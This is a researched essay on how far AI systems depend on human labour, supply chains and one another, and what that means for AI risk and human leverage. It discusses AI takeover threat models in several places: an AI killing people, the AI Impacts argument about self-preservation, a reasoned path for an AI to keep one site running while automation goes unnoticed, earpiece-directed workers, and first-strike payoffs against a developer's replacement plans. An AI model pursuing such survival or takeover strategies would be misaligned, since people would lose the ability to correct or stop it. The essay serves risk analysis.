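# Are AI systems independent of people and of one another, and what follows for risk

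## What independence and isolation mean for an AI system

An AI system is independent of people to the extent that it can keep working when they stop helping it. It is isolated if nothing passes between it and any other AI system, or any person except its operators. Hardly any system in commercial use today fits either description. Yet much writing about the dangers of AI has imagined a single machine, built by one team, that improves itself until it needs nobody. Other writers expect many AI systems to develop within the ordinary economy and keep relying on it. The difference matters for control because people can switch off a system that needs them, or bargain over it. They have much less control over one that doesn't need them, and less still if their hospitals and power grids rely on it.

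### Models, copies and agents

The model behind a system like ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right more often. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips in a data centre and sends it some text. Anyone who has the file can also load it elsewhere, which creates a copy that has the same weights but runs separately. Popular models run as many copies at once, most of which have no contact with each other.

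An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines, over many steps, to complete a task. It usually consists of a copy of a model, standing instructions (the "system prompt"), a record of what has happened so far, and permission to use tools such as a browser or a payment account. Agents are harder to count than files. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, gives the example of seventeen running instances of Claude, which could count as one agent or as seventeen. A copy of an agent can include the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation as well. Agents also change as the developer updates the weights, the user edits the instructions, and the conversation grows, and there is no obvious point at which one agent ends and another begins. "A hundred agents" may therefore mean the products of a hundred companies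 or a hundred running copies of the same model.

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop runs on chips in a data centre, which needs electricity, cooling and staff. The shop probably rents computing power from a cloud host or pays the model's developer, who may rent from one. To do anything useful, the agent has to call software tools such as the order database, the email server and the bank's payment system. It reads messages from customers and sometimes from other people's agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions new technical standards for such connections, including Agent2Agent, for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools and data.

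### Four questions that the word "independent" covers

*Does the AI need people?* One party depends on another to the extent that it would lose something it needs, or could do less, if the other stopped cooperating. The refund agent depends on people it never deals with. If a cooling pump in the data centre fails and no technician comes, the agent stops. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI with enough machines and industry to maintain itself and grow without human labour.

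An AI system's failure does more harm when people can no longer do the work themselves. Suppose the shop dismissed its clerks when it bought the agent. When the pump fails and the agent stops working, nobody left at the shop knows how to issue a refund. If the shop had kept its clerks, the same failure would lose it only an afternoon. For a whole society, the worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions rely on AI in place of human work.

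*Can the AI exchange information with other systems?* Tomašev and colleagues imagine two AI personal assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, each for a different user. One user cares about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and one gives way in return for payment from the other. Neither needs the other much, but each changes what the other does. Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" for how much events inside a market of AI agents can affect the world outside it, and vice versa. They want some insulation because of episodes like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that they trace to automated trading. But they think a fully sealed market would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. No single company can choose the level of permeability, because it results from everyone's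 choices together.

*Do the AI's failures coincide with those of other systems?* Two systems are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Suppose an accountant runs every invoice past two AI checkers, each of which misses one error in twenty. If the checkers are statistically independent, both will miss the same error one time in four hundred (1/20 × 1/20). If they are the same model under two brand names, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the rate of shared misses will rise towards one in twenty and the second checker will add little. Errors are correlated when different systems make them together more often than chance would produce.

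The two checkers may be isolated from each other, never having exchanged a message, but they still fail together because they share an origin. Cutting the channels between systems does not address that shared origin or the cooling pump.

### One project that outgrows the world around it

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of the argument was about how much a single project needs from outside.

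*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argues that futurists share a bias toward expecting far too much self-sufficiency, whether in space colonies, refrigerator-sized factories that could make almost anything, or thinking machines. A worldwide division of labour had made people rich, and Hanson doubted that they would give it up. A small group could race ahead of everyone only if progress in its technology depended solely on advances in that same technology, which the group could keep producing at will, and if this progress alone were enough to give the group control over everyone else. Hanson wrote that no technology so far had met both conditions. The essay allows that high self-sufficiency is physically possible but argues that it is uneconomical. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

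In the debate, Hanson illustrated this with UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another in secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who meant to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that Engelbart had a few big insights, but a good tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

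Yudkowsky observed in his post *Total Nano Domination* (27 November 2008) that a software builder like Engelbart still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. However good its software gets, the team cannot improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper while outsiders produce them, so a project's gains compound only through the work it does itself.

Yudkowsky expressed this with *k*, a number borrowed from reactor physics. Here it means roughly the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself (1 / (1 − 0.9)), before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round brings larger gains than the last, and after fifty rounds the gains per round have grown more than a hundredfold. Leaving important inputs to outsiders lowers *k*. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have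 raised *k* above 1 even with a private chip plant and power station.

Yudkowsky assumed that a project could "swallow" its supply chain and so become independent. He worked this out first for nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that build things atom by atom and could make their own solar cells and spare parts. He granted that self-supply comes in degrees. A factory might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one last expensive chip. Even at 99%, whoever makes the chip can stop the factory. He was also willing to believe that progress would be gradual, with no country gaining a sudden lead, but he thought the race would become less stable as each competitor swallowed more of its chain. Today, a laboratory battery that performs 50% better has little practical effect until someone builds a plant to make it. If countries could rebuild everything at once, a rival could have that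 battery in its weapons within minutes.

He expected the process to be faster with AI, because part of the supply chain is research, and a system that can do AI research can improve itself. Yudkowsky suggested that it might get extra computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or by renting more cloud capacity. Either way, it would run on machines that other people own, power and repair. Such an AI could stop needing its makers' ideas long before it stopped needing human industry, and in the meantime the owners could still withhold the machines, power and repairs it depended on.

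Yudkowsky also expected AIs to trade little. He argued that two AIs that see the same apple form concepts of it in what are effectively different languages, and that just creating a language for differently designed systems to share facts would take an immense amount of work. He thought trade with people was even less promising, because human neurons run at about a hundred cycles a second and cannot be upgraded, which would make humanity like a country in which no one can invest.

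Both debaters have turned out to be partly wrong. Agents from different developers now exchange facts, code and prices in plain English, which Yudkowsky thought would be laborious, although nobody can simply copy what one model has learned from its weights into a model of another design. General-purpose language models fit Yudkowsky's expectations about generality far better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a system to replace a person in one demanding job, such as biology research, unless it could also learn many other jobs. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for human in conversation.

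### Many systems that grow up inside an economy

Hanson's alternative was a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared components. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that a developer can add or swap. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole AI sector might grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need a dense series of deep architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough. He also denied that automation leads producers to make everything they need themselves, because different groups could automate different stages of production and ship parts to one another, much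 as they do now.

Yudkowsky replied that even if no AI outpaces the other AIs, the AIs together may outpace people, and they could then easily agree to cut the slow, unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson answered that large-scale coordination depends on institutions, that AIs would need those institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it is far from easy to exterminate people while leaving such institutions intact. This is a serious answer but a limited one, because AIs could need each other and law without needing human labour. People would then be safe only as a by-product, for as long as AIs share their institutions with people and cannot easily set up their own.

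Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled their disagreement. In 2011 they debated again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The proposition was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson, but he warns against reading much into it.

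In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took an engineering approach that started from how people actually produce AI, which is through research and development. That work consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks, so AI technology can speed up its own progress across many separate systems without any one of them rewriting itself. The end point is "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), such as translation, design and the development of new services. Agents are one kind of product among the rest. According to Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the comprehensiveness of these services provides the generality meant by the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

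On this account, a project gains little by being self-contained. By the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the rest of the world would already have comparable capabilities, and the agent would be of little use. The argument is weakest on demand, because an owner may want an agent that earns money unsupervised, and a catalogue of bounded services does not supply one. Drexler also saw risks even in a world of AI services, and warned that those services could help people build dangerous agents.

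Drexler's picture also does not require people to keep doing the work. They set goals, approve and monitor, and Drexler argued that this need not slow research down. But a translation service can run without a supervisor, though not without electricity. People have that role because designers give it to them, and designers could stop. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, though language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

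More recently, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the same view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue from history that language, writing and bureaucracy each raised human intelligence by pooling minds. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several perspectives while working on a problem, and that this accounts for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. They tested this by deliberately amplifying the debate. They also describe agents that copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and recombine the results.

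That last example fits their thesis less well than they suppose. A thousand copies of one agent share one set of weights, one developer and quite possibly one cloud host. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copying an agent adds plenty of parallel work but perhaps little diversity. The same paper treats coordination among many agents as a plausible path to superintelligence, so a group of AIs could collectively surpass people, and the number of systems does not show who could stop them.

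### Who loses what if cooperation stops

A more useful question is who would be hurt by a break. Leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by withholding something it needs or by penalising it. The first kind exists only when the other party needs something. Today's systems belong in the top row of the table below, in the left or right column depending on whether the clerks are still available to do the work. Yudkowsky's runaway project belongs in the bottom row. The cells are extremes, and real cases fall between them and shift with time. A hospital may manage without its software for an hour but not for a month. People are also not a single party, since the technicians who could shut a system down may work for the company that profits from it.

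| | People need the AI | People do not need the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs people | Both lose. The AI stops for want of power, chips or repair, and people lose the work it did. Each side has leverage. | The AI stops. People lose little, and the leverage is theirs. |
| The AI does not need people | People lose services that they can no longer provide for themselves. The AI keeps running, and leverage lies with whoever controls it, or with the AI if nobody does. | Neither loses anything it needs. Neither can move the other by withholding help, only by imposing costs, as in a conflict. |

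## What an AI data centre needs from people

In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and published an unusually detailed count of what broke. A cluster like that needs people to supply electricity, cooling, repairs, spare parts and, eventually, new chips. If everyone left at once, the machines would probably shut down within days, although most of the chips would still work years later.

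### Power and cooling

People run and repair the power stations, lines and substations that supply the data centre's electricity. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of chips may pause together to save their work or to wait for one another. The data centre's power consumption can then jump or drop instantly by tens of megawatts, which stretches the limits of the grid. Software already does much of the matching of supply to demand, and many power stations need few staff on an ordinary day, but crews still inspect and overhaul the equipment and repair the lines after storms.

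A large data centre typically has backup batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. After that, somebody has to drive in more diesel. Some newer AI sites burn gas in their own turbines, so instead of the grid they depend on a pipeline and on mechanics who maintain the turbines.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so pumps and fans have to run whenever the chips do. If the cooling stops, the chips slow down and then shut themselves off, usually within minutes. Even with the cooling working, Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips adjusted to the midday heat. Cooling mostly runs automatically, and it rarely fails while people maintain it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 2 of 678 interruptions to cooling in a later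 Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is little evidence of how long the pumps and filters would last without servicing.

### A breakdown every three hours

Over 54 days the Llama 3 training job stopped 466 times. Meta's planned maintenance and other deliberate changes accounted for 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, and faults in the GPUs' fast memory caused 72. Most of the rest came from software bugs and from faults in network cables and many smaller parts.

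One broken part can halt all 16,384 chips because they work in lockstep, and each has to exchange results with the others before any can start the next step. The job then has to restart from its last saved state. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and people had to step in significantly only three times. Software handled the other interruptions. Software can drop a faulty machine and restart the job, but a technician has to replace the broken part before the machine can be used again, and the job keeps its full size only as long as there are working machines in reserve.

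Meta's newer figures show fewer interruptions per server but more overall. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the 32,000-GPU job, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. But at 100,000 GPUs Meta sees a failure every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. In response, the team divided the chips into groups of several thousand, each of which trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and regularly shares what it has learned with the others. When a chip fails, only its group drops out. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time left for training to 80%.

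Engineers still have to investigate some faults. Numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. They included "silent data corruption", in which a machine produces wrong numbers without reporting a fault. Meta traced all 37 to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case the only clue was that 32 adjacent numbers, out of two trillion in the model, had shot up. So in 2026 software does most of the detecting and restarting, engineers investigate the unusual cases, and people still replace parts by hand.

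### Spare parts and new chips

Stocking spare parts delays the problem, but not for every part. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, more than any other cause. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. It sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot replace a bad stack of memory on its own and in effect needs a spare GPU. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters and notes that the vendor had to repair many of the faults.

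There are fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. To make the wafers for these chips, manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The research group AI Impacts says that much of the knowledge at each step is in engineers' heads, that engineers pass it on by apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

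Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, with overhead vehicles that carry wafers from machine to machine. People mainly maintain and adjust the equipment. Mines and construction sites use far more human labour. Losing any of these suppliers would not affect a running data centre for months, and perhaps not for years.

### How long the chips would last

Suppose that power and cooling somehow continued and nobody repaired or replaced a chip. If every chip has the same chance of failing each year, whatever its age, the number still working after *t* years is

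N(t) = N₀e^(−ft)

where N₀ is the number at the start and *f* is the yearly failure rate. The Llama 3 figures give a rough value for *f*. The 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults come to 220 in 54 days, or 1.34% of 16,384 chips, which is about 9% a year. Half the chips are gone when e^(−0.09t) = ½, so t = ln 2 / 0.09, or about 7.7 years. Of the original 16,384, roughly 15,000 would still work after one year, 10,400 after five and 2,700 after twenty. Sixteen such chips are enough to run a copy of the largest Llama 3 model, so even the last remnant could hold more than a hundred copies.

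The diesel would have run out more than seven years before the halfway point. Without people, the power fails first, followed by the cooling or the network when a part breaks and nobody repairs it. The chips last longest.

The formula is crude. It treats every fault as permanent, which makes the half-life too short, because many chips recover. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which it fixed 73%. If those shares held for chip faults, the half-life would be about 10 years and 28 years respectively. The formula also ignores wear, which makes the half-life too long. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at 5–7 years.

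The formula also counts only chips, but a failed power supply can shut down eight healthy GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that if every link between a server and the network lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still have its first link failure in under half an hour. Other parts slow down without failing, which delays every chip that has to wait for them.

Newer chips may not be more reliable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is about 22 failures a year for every 100 chips, compared with a rate of 17 for all unexpected interruptions in the training of Llama 3. Seventeen failures are too few to show that the B200 is less reliable, but they don't suggest that it is much more reliable.

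### Why killing everyone would doom the AI too

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose such a conflict, because the AI needs people to keep it running. If everyone dropped dead tomorrow, the grid would fail and nobody would make new GPUs.

AI Impacts accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to run the supply chain itself, but says its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. It could try them beforehand, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also coerce or persuade the people who have the skills. But they are numerous and spread around the world, and winning over all the necessary ones would be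 much harder than winning over a small group it chose. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so wants to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone, though AI Impacts notes that humans do sometimes commit murder-suicide.

This is a good argument against the sudden version and a weaker one against slower versions. A reader's comment on the post complains that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. The decay figures suggest that such an attempt would start with keeping one site powered, cooled and patched, because an AI that could do that would not need a chip plant at once and would have years to learn. The point about detection has a bigger weakness. Companies are already trying to automate factories, mines and chip plants, openly and for profit. If they succeed, people will have done the AI's rehearsal for it, and nobody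 would treat that as a warning.

### What self-sufficient AI would require

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks when AI could do without human suppliers. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Survival alone would not meet the definition. The AIs might at first run more copies on the same chips by improving their software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and find substitutes for materials that ran short.

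The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run a power station through robots would still fail the test if people had kept that job and the site had no robots. Cotra expects any such gap between ability and installation to last no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. She also warns that AI could take over while it still needs people for physical work, so people should put safeguards in place before it becomes self-sufficient.

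In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides progress towards that point into stages, using farming as an example. If nobody could work on farms, the tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. If the machines vanished instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

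Cotra applies these three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from mines and power stations to finished chips. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and would not be shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a somewhat similar forecast, putting the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

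Production would follow, because the AIs resulting from this process could learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need. Adequacy in production is roughly the same as bare self-sufficiency. Cotra says the remaining work is mainly installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Most of the disagreement about her forecast is over how long that would take.

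### Cotra and Lee on robots

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, debated the forecast with her in *Asterisk* magazine in June 2026 (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In his experience, things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he tried Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

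He doubts that robots have good enough hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Results since the debate favour her view. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 2 can drive the five-fingered, 22-joint hand of the Apollo 2 humanoid to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced an improved model on 10 November. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists some of the gains over the earlier model. Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging cup from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. If both models drove the same robots,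 as a fair comparison requires, the hardware could already do these tasks before the software improved.

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial that comes closer to real work. Apollo 2 robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers, with a 96% success rate. Lee had argued that factories do better with a cheap fixed robot and a person who brings it the parts. He expected people to keep doing jobs like sorting and fetching parts, so the trial is some evidence against his view. But a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a shift at that rate would get 40 wrong, and someone would have to correct them. Lee also points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that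 nobody could predict how long the remaining fraction would take.

Lee's stronger objection concerns repair. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks after a few days. The Mercedes-Benz result does not resolve this objection, because Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

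The number of robots at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Cotra mentions production of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year and asks whether one should extrapolate if output doubled annually. Ten years of such growth, starting from 10,000, would produce about 10 million robots. That would be enough if, as she supposes, an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion, and the total would not pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. These totals assume that no robot wears out. If each lasted only a year, about 5 million would be at work at the end of the decade. If each lasted a week, about 100,000 would be.

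Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn the rest by reading and by trial and error. Meta's data centres offer a small example in her favour. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool to find which server has made a training job hang, a task that used to take an experienced engineer. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. But a chip plant could hardly afford to break a lithography machine 1,500 times to test a similar tool.

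Whether it pays to automate a chip plant depends on what is holding production back. Lee grants that more plants would be very profitable, but wonders what replacing the workers would add beyond saving their salaries if the shortage is of experts. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, so anything that speeds up construction is worth a great deal. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the harder case of the thousands of obscure components in the supply chain. Training AI to make just one of them would rarely be worth the effort. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which again raises the problems of robot hands and repair costs.

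Her argument doesn't depend entirely on humanoid robots. Much more intelligent AI might bypass factories by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can replicate themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. No robot trial provides evidence about this route. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people redesigned equipment for them, for example with bigger knobs.

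Considering robots alone, better-than-even odds within ten years look too high, because success would require a decade of doubling and machines that last, and there is no evidence of either yet. Lee's figure of under 10% within twenty years looks too low. Fourteen years of doubling would meet the lower end of his own requirement, and the software is improving faster than his comparison with delivery robots suggests.

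### People with earpieces

Cotra also proposed a weaker milestone, in which about a thousand unskilled people keep a population of AIs going by wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hoped that people would not put up with it. He rejected the figure of a thousand because someone has to be on site wherever machines can't manage a task, whether at a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or a crawl space. He first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions.

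Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls, because it matters a great deal for takeover. AI that needed only a thousand people could rely on volunteers or captives, but a million would be much harder to recruit or guard.

The number of people an AI needs also depends on how long it has to last. To replace its chips, it needs workers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and North Carolina, along with everyone who supplies them. To keep a data centre running for five years on the chips it already has, it needs a power supply, a cooling plant and people who can move parts from broken servers to working ones. That workforce is far smaller, and an AI could direct it by earpiece much sooner. Whatever a refusal to work might win in a bargain, one by power-station crews would take effect within days, while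 one by chipmakers would take years.

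## Trade between people and AI: a bargaining model

An AI that depends on power-station crews and chipmakers has a reason to keep them alive and willing to work, and people who profit from AI have a reason to keep it running. Several writers hope that this mutual need will keep the relationship good for both sides however capable AI becomes. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a small mathematical model and concludes that trade protects people only while they have something the AI would be worse off without.

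### Why mutual need might last

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less valuable work to do it than others would. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour of a doctor's work and $2,000 in an hour of an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but it produces $1,000 more as an engineer than as a doctor, so it does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that this would still hold if computing became cheaper, because a richer society will bid up the price of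 AI's best uses.

The argument holds only if AI is limited by something people can do without, such as computer chips but not energy. If more energy were all it took to make more AI, Smith says, it could be profitable to starve people and use their energy for AI. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they took up urban land and human care that became more valuable elsewhere. Smith thinks chips will probably stay scarce for reasons other than energy, since the cost of a chip plant has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. In the repost, he nevertheless treats the essay as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can take.

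Hanson relies on shared institutions, especially law, as he did against Yudkowsky. *Prefer law to values* (Hanson, 2009) compares a future with very capable robots to having to retire in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson argues that if people and robots shared a system of law, people could live comfortably on what they own, whatever the robots value. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he adds that the most promising safeguard is strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which an older generation pays a younger one to stay loyal.

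In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose extending the law to AI systems themselves. They start from the present position, in which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and a capable AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

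A treaty not to fight would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that the two sides could make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals, but at some discount rates no number of deals would be enough. A party that values each deal 1% less than the one before would value an endless series of them at only 300 (3 / 0.01). Trade would be worth more than an attack only if the discount were below 0.06% per deal, which is plausible if deals come every few minutes but much less so if they come once a year.

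Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But that evidence comes from groups with similar abilities. Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AI within a wide range around human-level ability, and they would not give AI rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself. They accept that the plan fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI, or if AI runs short of energy, which people also need.

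### What each side falls back on

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, while Mohseni compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, which is a harder standard to meet. In bargaining theory, a party will accept any deal that beats its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the talks failed. It may therefore accept a deal that leaves it worse off than it was in the past. Suppose a shop earns its owner $50,000 a year until a supermarket opens next door and cuts that to $20,000. The owner then accepts a job at the supermarket for $25,000. Both gain from the deal, but the owner would be better off if the supermarket had never come.

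In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI's "goal" means whatever AI systems reliably act to bring about, and implies nothing about their inner states. The right-hand column below gives values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability: output towards its own goal per unit of resources | 100 |
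| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that remains without people | varies |
| x̄ | The smallest share that sustains human work, institutions and infrastructure | 0.05 |
| x_h | The share that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 at first |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |

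People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. AI raises s. People are as well off as before when sx = 1, so the share they need is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they need a fifth of them to live as well as before.

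The AI produces κ(1 − x) if people get at least x̄, and only θκ(1 − x) if they get less. Without people, it produces nothing when θ = 0 and loses no output when θ = 1.

### When trade can help both sides

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, so that it gives up resources only to get more output. Without people, and with all the resources, it would produce θκ. It gains from a partnership only if

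κ(1 − x) > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ

People gain only if x is above x_h, and x must also be at least x̄ or the work stops. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability, κ, cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the first inequality. An AI that becomes ten times more capable produces ten times as much with or without people. At κ = 100 and θ = 0.5, it makes 50 alone, but keeps 70 if it works with people and gives them a share of 0.3. At κ = 1,000,000, it makes 500,000 alone and keeps 700,000 with people, so the same deal is still worth making.

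In the example x_h is 0.2 and x̄ is smaller, so trade can work only while θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.9 the AI makes 90 alone but only 80 if it leaves people the 0.2 they need. It would give them at most 0.1, which would leave them with about 62% of their former welfare.

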